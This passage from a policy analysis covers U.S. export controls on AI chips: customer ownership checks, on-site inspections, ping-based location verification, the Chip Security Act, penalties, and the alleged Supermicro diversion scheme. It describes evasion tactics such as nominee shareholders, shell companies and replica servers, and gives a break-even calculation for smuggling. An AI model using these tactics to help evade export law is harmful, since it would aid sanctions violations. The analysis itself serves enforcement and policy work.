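A provider usually starts by asking a new customer for its certificate of incorporation, its directors and shareholders, and proof that the person opening the account can act for the company. If a shareholder is another company, the provider asks who owns that company, and continues until it reaches individuals or a parent that nobody else controls. It then checks every name against the Entity List and similar registers, and notes where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

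Suppose a Singapore company applies to rent 2,000 H100s. Its only shareholder is a company in the British Virgin Islands, whose only shareholder is an accountant in Singapore. The accountant is a nominee who holds the shares for a developer in Shanghai under a private contract. Even if the provider follows the chain of shareholders to the end and every document is genuine, it will wrongly identify the accountant as the ultimate owner.

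Checking names against a list doesn't help much here, because a new shell company won't be on it. Investigators can sometimes work out later who owns such a company. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit networks, mapped the corporate structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer, but American officials were already scrutinising the company.

A real business can also order on someone else's behalf. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million chiplets, which are parts of a processor, for the Chinese design firm Sophgo. The committee says Sophgo ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei, which has been under a strict U.S. export ban since 2020. A check of Sophgo's documents would have shown a real chip designer with a plausible reason to order chips.

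When cloud capacity is resold, each business in the chain normally knows only its own customer. A data centre might lease servers to a cloud firm, which rents them to a reseller, which rents them to the final user. The data centre can demand the names of the cloud firm's customers, but the cloud firm may refuse, because the data centre could then approach those customers directly. Even if the cloud firm agrees, the data centre is relying on another company's checks. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese-linked users have hidden their identities behind intermediaries in countries with permissive cloud rules.

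A customer's finances can reveal more than its ownership papers. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance used the provider Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about twenty-five times the value of the hardware that Aolani reportedly had before. A supplier that compared the order with Aolani's accounts would have had good reason to ask who was paying. The arrangement may well have been lawful at the time, but a barred company could use the same arrangement.

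A careful provider therefore also looks at who pays the bills, who guarantees the debts, whose engineers set up the servers and where the finished models go. These checks are slow, and a determined customer can disguise some of this information. But the checks are based on who acts like the customer, which is harder to fake than the name on the contract.

### Visiting the building

BIS traditionally finds out where goods are through end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer. A visit before BIS grants a licence can show whether the buyer has a real business and a building with enough power and cooling for the chips. A visit after delivery can show whether the chips are there.

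An inspector can detect missing chips without checking every one. Suppose an operator bought 10,000 chips and secretly sent 1,000 of them to China. If the inspector picks 29 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one is missing (0.9 to the power of 29 is about 0.05). If only 100 chips are gone, the inspector needs to pick about 300 for the same chance.

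An inspection works only if the inspector can tell a real chip from a fake. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research group BISI, warns that operators can pass an audit by showing non-working replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. Inspectors can guard against this by switching the servers on and having the chips identify themselves electronically, but that takes more time and skill than reading labels.

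An operator that knows when the inspector is coming can also prepare. In a letter quoted by the House committee, members of Congress wrote that American officials checking chipmaking tools in China need permission from the Chinese authorities, can wait weeks or months for it, and make the visit under escort. Checks on H200s in China would presumably face the same difficulties.

Suppliers can inspect too, and they know their products better than BIS does. But a supplier that finds a problem may lose a customer, so it has a reason not to look hard. In May 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers monitored themselves carefully, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). On 3 December 2026 Huang told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips.

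Inventories are cheaper than visits. If an operator reports the serial number and location of each chip, BIS can compare the report with suppliers' sales and with earlier reports. This can expose careless mistakes, and a false inventory gives BIS a clear violation to punish. But an inventory can't prove that the chips are there, because an operator that has sold them can leave them on the list.

*US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that U.S. authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. The trackers can help build a criminal case against people investigators already suspect, but they aren't a practical way to watch every data centre.

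### BIS's resources

BIS has little money for this work. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, put the agency's total budget at $191 million, of which about $55 million was for enforcing export controls. The White House had asked for $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year, an increase of 64 per cent. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double the enforcement budget.

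The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) uses an average cost of $240,000 a year for each additional BIS employee. At that rate, $55 million would pay for about 230 people, with nothing left for travel or computers. Those people have to enforce controls on all sensitive commercial exports, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and only a few of them work abroad. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS is already stretched thin by checking hardware exports. Checking who rents the hardware would add to that work.

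Rewards for informants could help at low cost. An engineer at a data centre may know who the real customer is, whether any chips have been removed and roughly what the rest are used for. CNAS recommended copying the reward programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, where informants' reports have contributed to at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create such a programme at BIS (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

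### Measuring distance by delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. The method favoured in most proposals is ping-based location verification, which measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. GPS is a poor choice because its signals are weak indoors and easy to fake.

1. A landmark, a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
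2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied. The owner can't have recorded the reply in advance, because the number is new.
4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and a message has to go there and back, so:

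maximum distance = (delay ÷ 2) × 200 kilometres per millisecond

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, after 4 milliseconds. The signal has about 2 milliseconds to travel each way and covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre, so the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away. A reply from China's island province of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre, or about 13 over a radio link at the full speed of light, so the chip is not in China.

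If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, possibly in Hainan. But it might also be in Johor, with the reply delayed by a congested network or a roundabout route. A short delay can prove that a chip is nearby, but a long one leaves its location uncertain. The test is still useful because an owner can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so an honest owner has a reason to keep the connection quick.

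Landmarks in several places narrow down the location, since the chip must be within range of all of them. Kohls and colleagues (2022) reported a median error of under 100 kilometres for estimates of this kind. The experts whom Tang and Tran consulted expected early versions for AI chips to be accurate only to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always enough near a border. Hanoi, for example, is about 140 kilometres from China. A landmark in Hanoi would solve much of the problem there, because a reply within a millisecond would put the chip within about 100 kilometres of it.

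The more serious weaknesses involve cheating. If an owner can extract the secret key, a computer in Singapore can answer for a chip in Shenzhen. An owner can also disconnect the chip. A chip that does not respond may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, in storage, or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the public internet for security. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026), who had recently been a policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation, writes that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. A demonstration with a cooperative owner is weak evidence of how well the method would work against an owner trying to cheat.

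Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ping-based checks with inspections, inventories, video tours and other methods in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They judged ping-based checks, backed by physical inspections, the most robust and feasible approach. A companion CSET analysis found that pings were more cost-effective than inspections, and recommended using a small number of inspections to follow up on suspicious results. For example, if 200 of an operator's 10,000 chips stop replying, an inspector can ask to see those 200.

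The CSET researchers also want a single body to know where each chip should be, even after it has changed hands several times. They want an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the landmarks, because a supplier has a conflict of interest when it checks on its own customers. But they warn that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention, and they see its main value as producing leads and making smuggling more expensive.

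Location is also only one of the three facts, so the chip in Johor would pass the test whether its user was a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese weapons laboratory.

### Nvidia's software and its objections

Nvidia already has software that can do some of this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The software can estimate which country a chip is in from network delays, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. It also reports power use and temperature. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that customers choose whether to use it, so an operator with something to hide can leave it off. In February 2026 the location feature appeared to work only on Blackwell chips, according to Tang and Tran, which would leave out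 the H100s and H200s already in use.

Nvidia objects to making such features compulsory. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers could also exploit a kill switch or secret way into a chip, and contrasted these with optional software that the user controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

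The security argument is strong against a kill switch, because anyone who gained control of it could shut down data centres around the world. It is weaker against a signed reply to a ping, which doesn't give an outsider control of the chip, though attackers can probe any software that answers messages from the internet. The two ideas are also not entirely separate. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for the method, suggested that regulators might one day be able to lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, although the mechanisms it described could not do this.

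The claim that tracking may be infeasible looks doubtful. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Even if Nvidia can build the feature, a determined smuggler might be able to defeat it.

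Nvidia also has to reassure its Chinese customers. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator questioned the company about claims, allegedly made by American experts, that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). After reports of hidden trackers in server shipments, Nvidia said it doesn't "install secret tracking devices" in its products, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia*.

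### What the chips are doing

A cloud provider can learn a lot about a customer's work without reading any of it. Tan notes that providers are technically able to monitor what customers run but generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. Recent Nvidia chips can limit that ability through "confidential computing", which encrypts a customer's data and programs so that the owner of the machine can't read them.

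Bills are the simplest source of evidence, because the provider already records how many chips each customer rents and for how long. These records put an upper limit on how much computing the customer can have done. A thousand H100s running for 30 days at their full theoretical 16-bit speed would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10^26 threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule for identifying the most advanced models. A bill for that rental would rule out a 10^26-operation training run on those chips, but it wouldn't show whether the customer trained a smaller model, ran an existing one or left the chips idle.

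Power use and network traffic can help show whether chips are training a model or running a chatbot. A training run typically keeps all its chips busy day and night, so power use stays high apart from brief dips when the chips pause together to exchange or save results. A chatbot's power use is more likely to rise and fall with the number of people using it. Chips that are training one model also exchange huge amounts of data with each other but send little out of the building, whereas a chatbot constantly exchanges small messages with the outside world.

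Training is easy to confuse with other work. Using a finished model to process millions of documents overnight keeps chips fully busy, as training does, and so does a weather simulation. A very large model has to run on several linked chips, and the traffic between them can resemble that of training. Developers also increasingly train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, so much of a training run now consists of running the model. A customer who knows what the provider is looking for can also run meaningless work to disguise the pattern.

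Customers can also split their work among providers. The experts in Tang and Tran's group reasoned that if a customer could divide a sensitive job among ten clusters, regulators would have to set their threshold about ten times lower to catch it. For the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres, this would mean a threshold of about 76 H100s instead of 758. Fewer than ten servers would then attract scrutiny, and far more universities and start-ups rent on that scale.

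Providers would have to compare payments, login times and patterns of use across many accounts to find the pieces of a divided job. Most of the people they monitored would be doing nothing wrong. Some members of the group replied that a well-chosen threshold would still affect few people, because ordinary research uses far less compute than the largest training runs. This argument is more convincing for a threshold aimed at those runs than for the November rule, whose threshold is low.

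None of these measurements shows what the computing is for, either. Training a model to translate novels could look the same on a power meter as training one to analyse intercepted messages.

How much this matters depends on the condition. A provider can obey a ban on serving a named company without knowing anything about that company's work. The November threshold depends on how much compute Chinese companies get, so a provider that has identified those customers can find the total in its billing records. But the exemption for recommender systems and the bans on weapons work depend on what the chips are doing, which is harder to check than who the customer is or how much compute it gets.

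| Tool | Who the customer is | Where the chips are | What the chips are doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership documents | Who signed, but not always who is behind them | No | No |
| On-site inspection | Only if the inspector sees customer records | Yes, on the day of the visit | Rarely |
| Operator's inventory | No | Only if the operator is honest | No |
| Ping-based check | No | Can rule out distant countries if the chip replies | No |
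| Billing records | Who holds the account | No | The maximum amount of computing |
| Power and network data | No | No | Clues to the type of work |
| Informant | Often | Often | Sometimes |

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. A later version, in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a U.S. arms embargo, or to any other country the department chooses. The department would have to report to Congress within 210 days and propose rules within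 270.

Besides trackers, Huizenga's text accepts regular on-site audits or inventories, and other methods that give "significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted. American companies can instead attest that they still have all their chips, if they show that they keep continuous and secure control of them. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. This is close to the flexible start the CSET researchers recommended, but it means that some operators might never have to install location software.

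The text addresses some of Nvidia's objections. It does not direct the department to require kill switches, physical changes to hardware, or features that stop a chip from working outside an approved area. It also excludes chips in the United States. The requirement would generally not apply to chips already installed abroad until someone moved or transferred them, so it would take years to cover most of the world's stock.

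The department could also keep a register of the location and "current end-user" of every covered chip, and require companies in the supply chain to provide the information. But under BIS's existing definition of an end user, the register would list a Malaysian operator but not its customer in Shanghai.

Supporters argue that better checks would allow more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says that without them BIS has to choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and generous approvals that allow smuggling. In line with this argument, Huizenga's text would have the department consider whether it could relax controls on chips that have security mechanisms. Relaxing controls would be risky if officials treated a successful ping as proof that an operator was obeying all its conditions, because a ping gives no information about the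 operator's customers.

The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten full-time employees to implement the Act, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That seems a small team to write the rules, process applications and follow up in dozens of countries on chips that stop replying. Much would depend on how well the landmarks and other automated checks worked.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Lawmakers then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over 50 years. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators had agreed on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported a day later that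 the House's final version included the act and that Congress was on course to pass the package within days.

BIS can use location checks without the Act where it already issues licences. CNAS suggested in 2025 that BIS could require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of importing them. Since November 2026 BIS has been able to attach that condition to licensed sales to local operators in Malaysia and the four other countries it has singled out. It would need a new rule or the Act to impose the same duty on the many buyers elsewhere who need no licence.

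## Why conditions do not stop chips from reaching barred users

Location checks and inspections can catch a licence holder that breaks the licence's terms, but they do little about buyers without one. Organisations that the United States has barred usually get their chips through such buyers.

1. A condition is the price of a permission. A Malaysian operator agrees to screen its customers because it can't lawfully get the chips otherwise.
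2. Conditions therefore bind companies that want permission and think they can get it.
3. A designated entity, such as a weapons laboratory on the Entity List, expects a refusal and doesn't ask.
4. It gets chips from an intermediary instead. The intermediary either bought them where nobody needed a licence or lied about the customer to obtain them.
5. If BIS tightens its conditions, compliant operators change what they do. The intermediary carries on as before, because it either has no conditions to obey or never meant to obey them.

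Suppliers apply for the licences, and they sometimes ask to sell to restricted organisations, so the claim that designated entities don't ask is a little too strong. Morrison Foerster's *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025) describes a law that requires BIS to report to Congress every year on its licensing for certain end users and countries, which suggests that some suppliers do apply. Many of these applications may be for ordinary goods, though. For chips like the H200, BIS's January 2026 terms exclude Entity List and military users, so a supplier gains nothing by naming one in an application.

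The claim about intermediaries has held up well. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected large-scale smuggling to run through third countries, with either many shell companies placing small orders with distributors or a few genuine cloud providers acting as fronts and ordering in bulk. CNAS based its 2025 smuggling estimate on the same two routes, but this isn't independent confirmation because Grunewald also worked on that estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power, reports in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that all known cases of chips leaving legitimate channels involved intermediaries. Most of those cases are still allegations that no court has tested.

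### What a tighter condition changes

Suppose BIS starts requiring every licensed operator in Malaysia to send it a list of customers each quarter.

An operator that already obeys its licence sends the list, pays for the extra paperwork and may drop a customer it can't identify. The condition still has some value in this case, because an honest operator can serve a barred user by mistake.

A licensed operator that secretly rents chips to a barred developer now has to end the rental or falsify the list. A false list is itself a violation, and BIS may find it easier to prove than the rental, so the condition makes cheating riskier for this operator.

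A company that bought its chips in 2024, when it needed no licence, does not have to send a list. The new condition would not stop it from selling those chips to a broker in Shenzhen.

A front company that got its licence by lying formally has no valid licence, since false statements make a licence void from the start. In practice it has to keep up the pretence, so it will send BIS a list of invented customers. Making one more false promise takes little effort. A condition that demands proof, such as a signed electronic reply from each chip, causes it much more trouble.

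Licence conditions bind only licensed operators, so they can reduce diversion by no more than those operators' share of it. Suppose barred users gain the use of 10,000 chips a year, 2,000 through licensed operators in breach of their conditions and 8,000 through companies with no valid licence. A condition that stopped half of the breaches would cut the total by 1,000 chips, or 10 per cent, and full compliance by licensed operators would cut it by 20 per cent. Nobody has published the real proportions, but the licensed share was probably small because buyers in most of the third countries involved needed no licence before November 2026.

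Tighter conditions can also push buyers towards smugglers. A Chinese internet company that is not on any list can buy chips under licence or illegally, and it may buy them illegally if the licence terms are onerous enough. There is some evidence of this from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. According to Epoch AI, the American restriction on the H20 in April 2025 increased the incentive to smuggle, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted it in July. China then restricted H20 imports, so it is hard to tell how long the effect lasted.

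That is a reason to set conditions that ordinary buyers can accept, but it doesn't apply to designated entities, which can't buy lawfully on any terms. A more generous supply could even help them, because it would put more chips inside China, where a barred laboratory could get them more easily.

### Liability follows the chip

The best reply to the argument is that a company without a licence is still subject to U.S. export law. Suppose a Thai company bought 1,000 H100s in early 2025, when it didn't need a licence, and now ships them to Shenzhen without one. Reexporting the chips to China does require a licence, so the company has broken the law even though no licence condition applied to it.

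Selling the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Bangkok would also break the law, because the headquarters test applies there too. So licence conditions are only one part of the law on these chips, and the bans that matter most to a smuggler don't depend on them.

The law also covers people who help others break it. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the EAR on violations, prohibits attempting, conspiring in, or aiding a violation, and doing business with intent to evade the rules. An accountant who knowingly sets up a shell company for a smuggler can be liable even if they never handle the chips.

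Liability also extends to anyone who deals in or services a chip while knowing of a violation connected with it. This rule, General Prohibition Ten in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, covers storing and transporting the chip too, and it applies to violations that are about to occur as well as those that already have. No licence exception overrides it, and BIS says it applies to third parties outside the United States.

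Suppose the Thai company's chips arrive in Shenzhen and some of the servers break down. An American server maker that knows how they got there can't repair them, a London bank can't lend against them, and a Singapore dealer can't buy them back. The owner can keep running the chips but has trouble doing anything with them that involves a reputable foreign company.

General Prohibition Ten is weak because it depends on knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies to look for "red flags", abnormal signs which suggest that goods are going to the wrong place. But a dealer two sales removed from the distributor may see nothing abnormal. Each extra sale makes it more likely that the next buyer is honestly unaware of any problem and so doesn't violate the prohibition.

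A company that unknowingly receives chips involved in an export violation may not even store them once it finds out. It can report the violation and ask BIS for permission to keep using or servicing them. If it sends them back to the United States instead, it only has to notify BIS.

BIS once used this kind of permission to collect information. After the embargo on Libya ended in 2004, it let companies service some illegally exported equipment there without a licence if they had played no part in the original export. Within 90 days, they had to report everything important they knew about how the equipment had arrived. A similar offer for AI chips could reveal a lot about smuggling routes. It would also keep smuggled chips running, a drawback that mattered less in Libya because the embargo was already over.

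### Fewer chips to divert, and better records

Every smuggled chip starts out in a legitimate channel, so defenders of licence conditions also argue that the conditions can reduce how many chips smugglers can buy. An operator that has to account for 10,000 chips every six months can't quietly sell 3,000 of them. If most operators in a region have the same duty, a broker has fewer possible sellers.

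This works only where buyers need a licence, so it supports licence requirements more than strict conditions. In its November 2026 rule, BIS required licences for Malaysia and four other countries, which largely ended unlicensed purchases there. A local intermediary must now lie to BIS, get its chips through an exempt American-owned company, or go to another country.

Three years earlier, Grunewald and Aird had suggested studying such a requirement for key third countries. Their list of ten likely transit places included all of BIS's five except Brazil, as well as India and Taiwan, which BIS left out. Smugglers who find Malaysia too difficult could move to India or Taiwan, although they would need new front companies and probably new suppliers.

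Having to lie on a licence application is also a real obstacle. A front company must give BIS the name of an end user and a description of its business, and falsifying either is a crime. The application also makes the company easier to find if its chips go missing, because it gives investigators names and signatures. If the company had bought without a licence, they might have only a supplier's invoice.

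Records can expose diversion long after it has happened. CNAS proposed that sellers notify BIS of every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip, and thought BIS could require this under its existing powers. If a chip later turned up in Shenzhen, BIS could look up its last known owner. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird had made a similar proposal for a central register of chips abroad. Either proposal would cover buyers that need no licence, which licence conditions can't do.

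Someone still has to follow up the records. BIS had 11 export control officers stationed abroad in 2025, with none assigned to dozens of countries, according to findings in an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). The head of BIS told Congress he would like 30.

### Blacklists and denial orders

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns of diversion, its quickest response is often to add the company to the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed, because that needs no court case. In the November 2026 rule, BIS threatened to add foreigners involved in evasion to the Entity List and impose temporary export bans on them.

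Being added to the Entity List seriously harms a company with a brand, staff and long-term suppliers, but it does much less harm to a shell company, because the owner can register another one under a new name. A rule covering affiliates, like the one BIS suspended, can catch a successor that the listed company openly owns, but it is less useful when a nominee holds the shares.

A denial order is stricter. It bars a company from taking any part in transactions subject to the EAR and bars everyone else from taking part in them with it. According to BIS's *Penalties*, the head of export enforcement can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side if a violation is imminent or under way. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. If the violations form a pattern, each renewal can last up to a year. After a conviction for an export offence, smuggling or certain related crimes,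 the Commerce Department can deny export privileges for up to ten years.

Both measures cut off future supply, so, like licence conditions, they do little to deter a company that exists for one deal. They deter the final user even less if it is a designated entity, because it is already on the list and has little left to lose.

### Fines and prison

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS gives that figure for 2025, and it still applies. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that a government shutdown left the October 2025 price index unpublished, so agencies could not calculate the usual increase.

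Wilful violations carry a criminal fine of up to $1 million, which is trivial compared with the value of a large chip shipment. They also carry a prison sentence of up to 20 years, which is a much greater deterrent, but only for people the United States can arrest. Courts can also order the forfeiture of seized property.

American enforcement is strongest against established companies. In testimony to a House subcommittee, BIS's enforcement chief listed three recent civil penalties, none of them for AI chips (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Cadence, which makes chip design software, had to pay $95 million over exports to companies on the Entity List. Exyte had to pay $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers within one country to listed companies. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment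 that went to a listed company.

The Applied Materials case shows how liability can follow an item. The equipment went to China through South Korea, and according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026), BIS rejected the argument that work done abroad could turn a product into a different one under the EAR. The shipments from South Korea therefore still needed American permission. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, reports that the penalty was exactly twice the value of the transactions, which implies sales of about $126 million. It adds that most companies settle for less than the maximum, often much less.

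Cadence, Exyte and Applied Materials all had businesses to protect. Such companies may pay even a very large penalty because they could otherwise lose their export privileges. BIS can make payment a condition of those privileges for up to two years. A shell company in Hong Kong with an empty bank account has no such reason to pay.

For the same reason, the money BIS brings in is a poor measure of deterrence. Peters testified that export enforcement received $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year and generated $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. (CNAS, using a budget document from March 2024, had put enforcement funding at $55 million.) These figures support a larger budget, but they don't measure how many smugglers gave up, and most of the money necessarily came from people and companies that could pay.

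Peters also told Congress that the maximum penalties were too low to deter violations, and compared them with the roughly $1.2 million per transaction allowed under the separate rules for arms exports. That comparison matters mostly for small sales, because the penalty for violating chip export rules can be as high as twice the transaction's value. For any sale above $600,000, that is already more than $1.2 million, so the flat sum doesn't affect the maximum for a large shipment of AI chips.

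A bill before Congress would raise both the flat maximum fine and the maximum based on the transaction's value. Representatives Keith Self and Michael McCaul introduced the House version, which would increase the flat maximum to $1.2 million (U.S. Congress, 2025). The Senate version would set the other maximum at four times the transaction's value, according to a summary on BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to WTF Vote's *119-hr5853*, and the Senate version went to the Banking Committee in June. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* described higher fines as still pending in September. It also observed that penalties were rising while the government's training and outreach for companies had slowed. That combination is odd if the government wants honest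 suppliers to spot smugglers.

### When smuggling pays

Suppose a middleman buys $100 million of chips and resells them in China for 1.5 times the price, the low end of the range Epoch AI gives as possible (1.5 to 2 times). Ignoring other costs, the profit is $50 million. If the authorities catch the middleman and can collect, they take the profit and impose the maximum civil penalty of $200 million.

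Let *p* be the chance of being caught and made to pay. The middleman gains $50 million with probability 1 − *p* and loses $200 million with probability *p*, so the deal breaks even when:

(1 − *p*) × 50 = *p* × 200

This gives *p* = 50 ÷ 250, or 20 per cent. On average, smuggling makes money if the chance is lower and loses money if it is higher. The size of the shipment does not change this threshold, because the profit and the penalty both grow in proportion to it.

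The result changes a lot with the resale price and with what the authorities can collect.

| What happens if the middleman is caught | Net loss | Smuggling pays if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Loses the profit and pays $200 million | $200 million | 20% |
| The same, but the resale price was twice the original | $200 million | 33% |
| Loses the profit and pays $400 million, as under the bill | $400 million | 11% |
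| Loses the chips before resale but pays no penalty | $100 million | 33% |
| Loses the profit, but only $10 million of the penalty is collectable | $10 million | 83% |
| Has already sold the chips, and nothing is collectable | None; keeps $50 million | Always pays |

In the last case, the middleman makes $50 million even if discovery is certain, and raising the maximum penalty to $400 million doesn't change that. Seizing the chips before the sale removes that profit, even if the company has no other assets, because the middleman has already paid for them.

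This calculation leaves out the costs of smuggling. Grunewald and Aird roughly estimated that a network of shell companies would get 20 per cent less computing power for its money than an ordinary buyer, and a cloud provider acting as a front 3 per cent less. In this example, that raises the middleman's outlay to $125 million with shell companies or about $103 million with a cloud front. At a resale price of $150 million, the break-even chance falls to about 11 per cent for the shell companies and stays at about 19 per cent for the cloud front. Both estimates had very wide ranges, so the main lesson is that honest suppliers can deter smuggling just by making it more expensive.

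Epoch AI's central guess is that 25 per cent of smuggling comes to light, but this includes cases that journalists uncovered and that never led to a penalty. The chance of being caught and penalised must therefore be lower, and for a shell company it may be close to zero. Comparing the 25 per cent directly with the 20 per cent would wrongly suggest that smuggling is a slightly bad bet.

Repeated smuggling is riskier than a single shipment because, as Epoch AI points out, catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals. If each of ten shipments has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, each looks profitable on its own. But there is about a 40 per cent chance that investigators discover at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If that leads them to the other nine and they can collect the full penalty on all ten, the series loses money on average. A smuggler can reduce this risk by using a different company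 for each shipment, provided investigators don't connect the companies.

Prison is hard to include in the calculation, because many people would refuse a 20 per cent chance of a long sentence however much they were paid. Criminal charges are therefore an especially important deterrent for employees of American suppliers and for foreign middlemen who travel to countries that cooperate with the United States. Peters pointed to recent indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida over alleged chip smuggling.

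Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China. A buyer there who knows where the chips came from probably violates General Prohibition Ten, but Chinese courts have no reason to enforce it. Unless the buyer has business or assets abroad, the main drawback is the higher price.

Enforcement is therefore often most promising against the supplier, because even a shell company has to buy from someone. The November 2026 rule requires chip exporters and data centres to check their customers for direct or indirect ownership from D:5 countries and Macau. A server maker with American offices and bank accounts can lose far more than its profit on one order if it ignores signs of diversion. CNAS also suggested letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, which would give a supplier's employees a reason to report violations.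 Like BIS, these plaintiffs would struggle to collect from companies without assets, so they would mostly sue companies with money.

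## Documented diversion and estimates of its scale

By April 2026, prosecutors and journalists had described about a dozen cases in which AI chips were allegedly diverted to China. Epoch AI counted about 157,000 chips in the cases from 2024 and 2025, with as much computing power as 282,000 H100s. The two largest cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90 per cent of that computing power, and no court has ruled on either.

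### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang worked for it in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that the scheme worked like this:

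1. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use.
2. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1.
3. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.
4. The defendants and Company-1's executives gave Supermicro false documents showing Company-1 as the end user.

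Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. They give a value for the servers that reached China in only one period, alleging that at least $510 million worth went there from late April to mid-May 2025. They also allege, in a passage Epoch AI quotes, that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants ended up in China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

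The alleged concealment also shows how weak a routine inspection can be. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers for Supermicro's auditors in August 2025 and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing the replicas, and prosecutors say they used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them.

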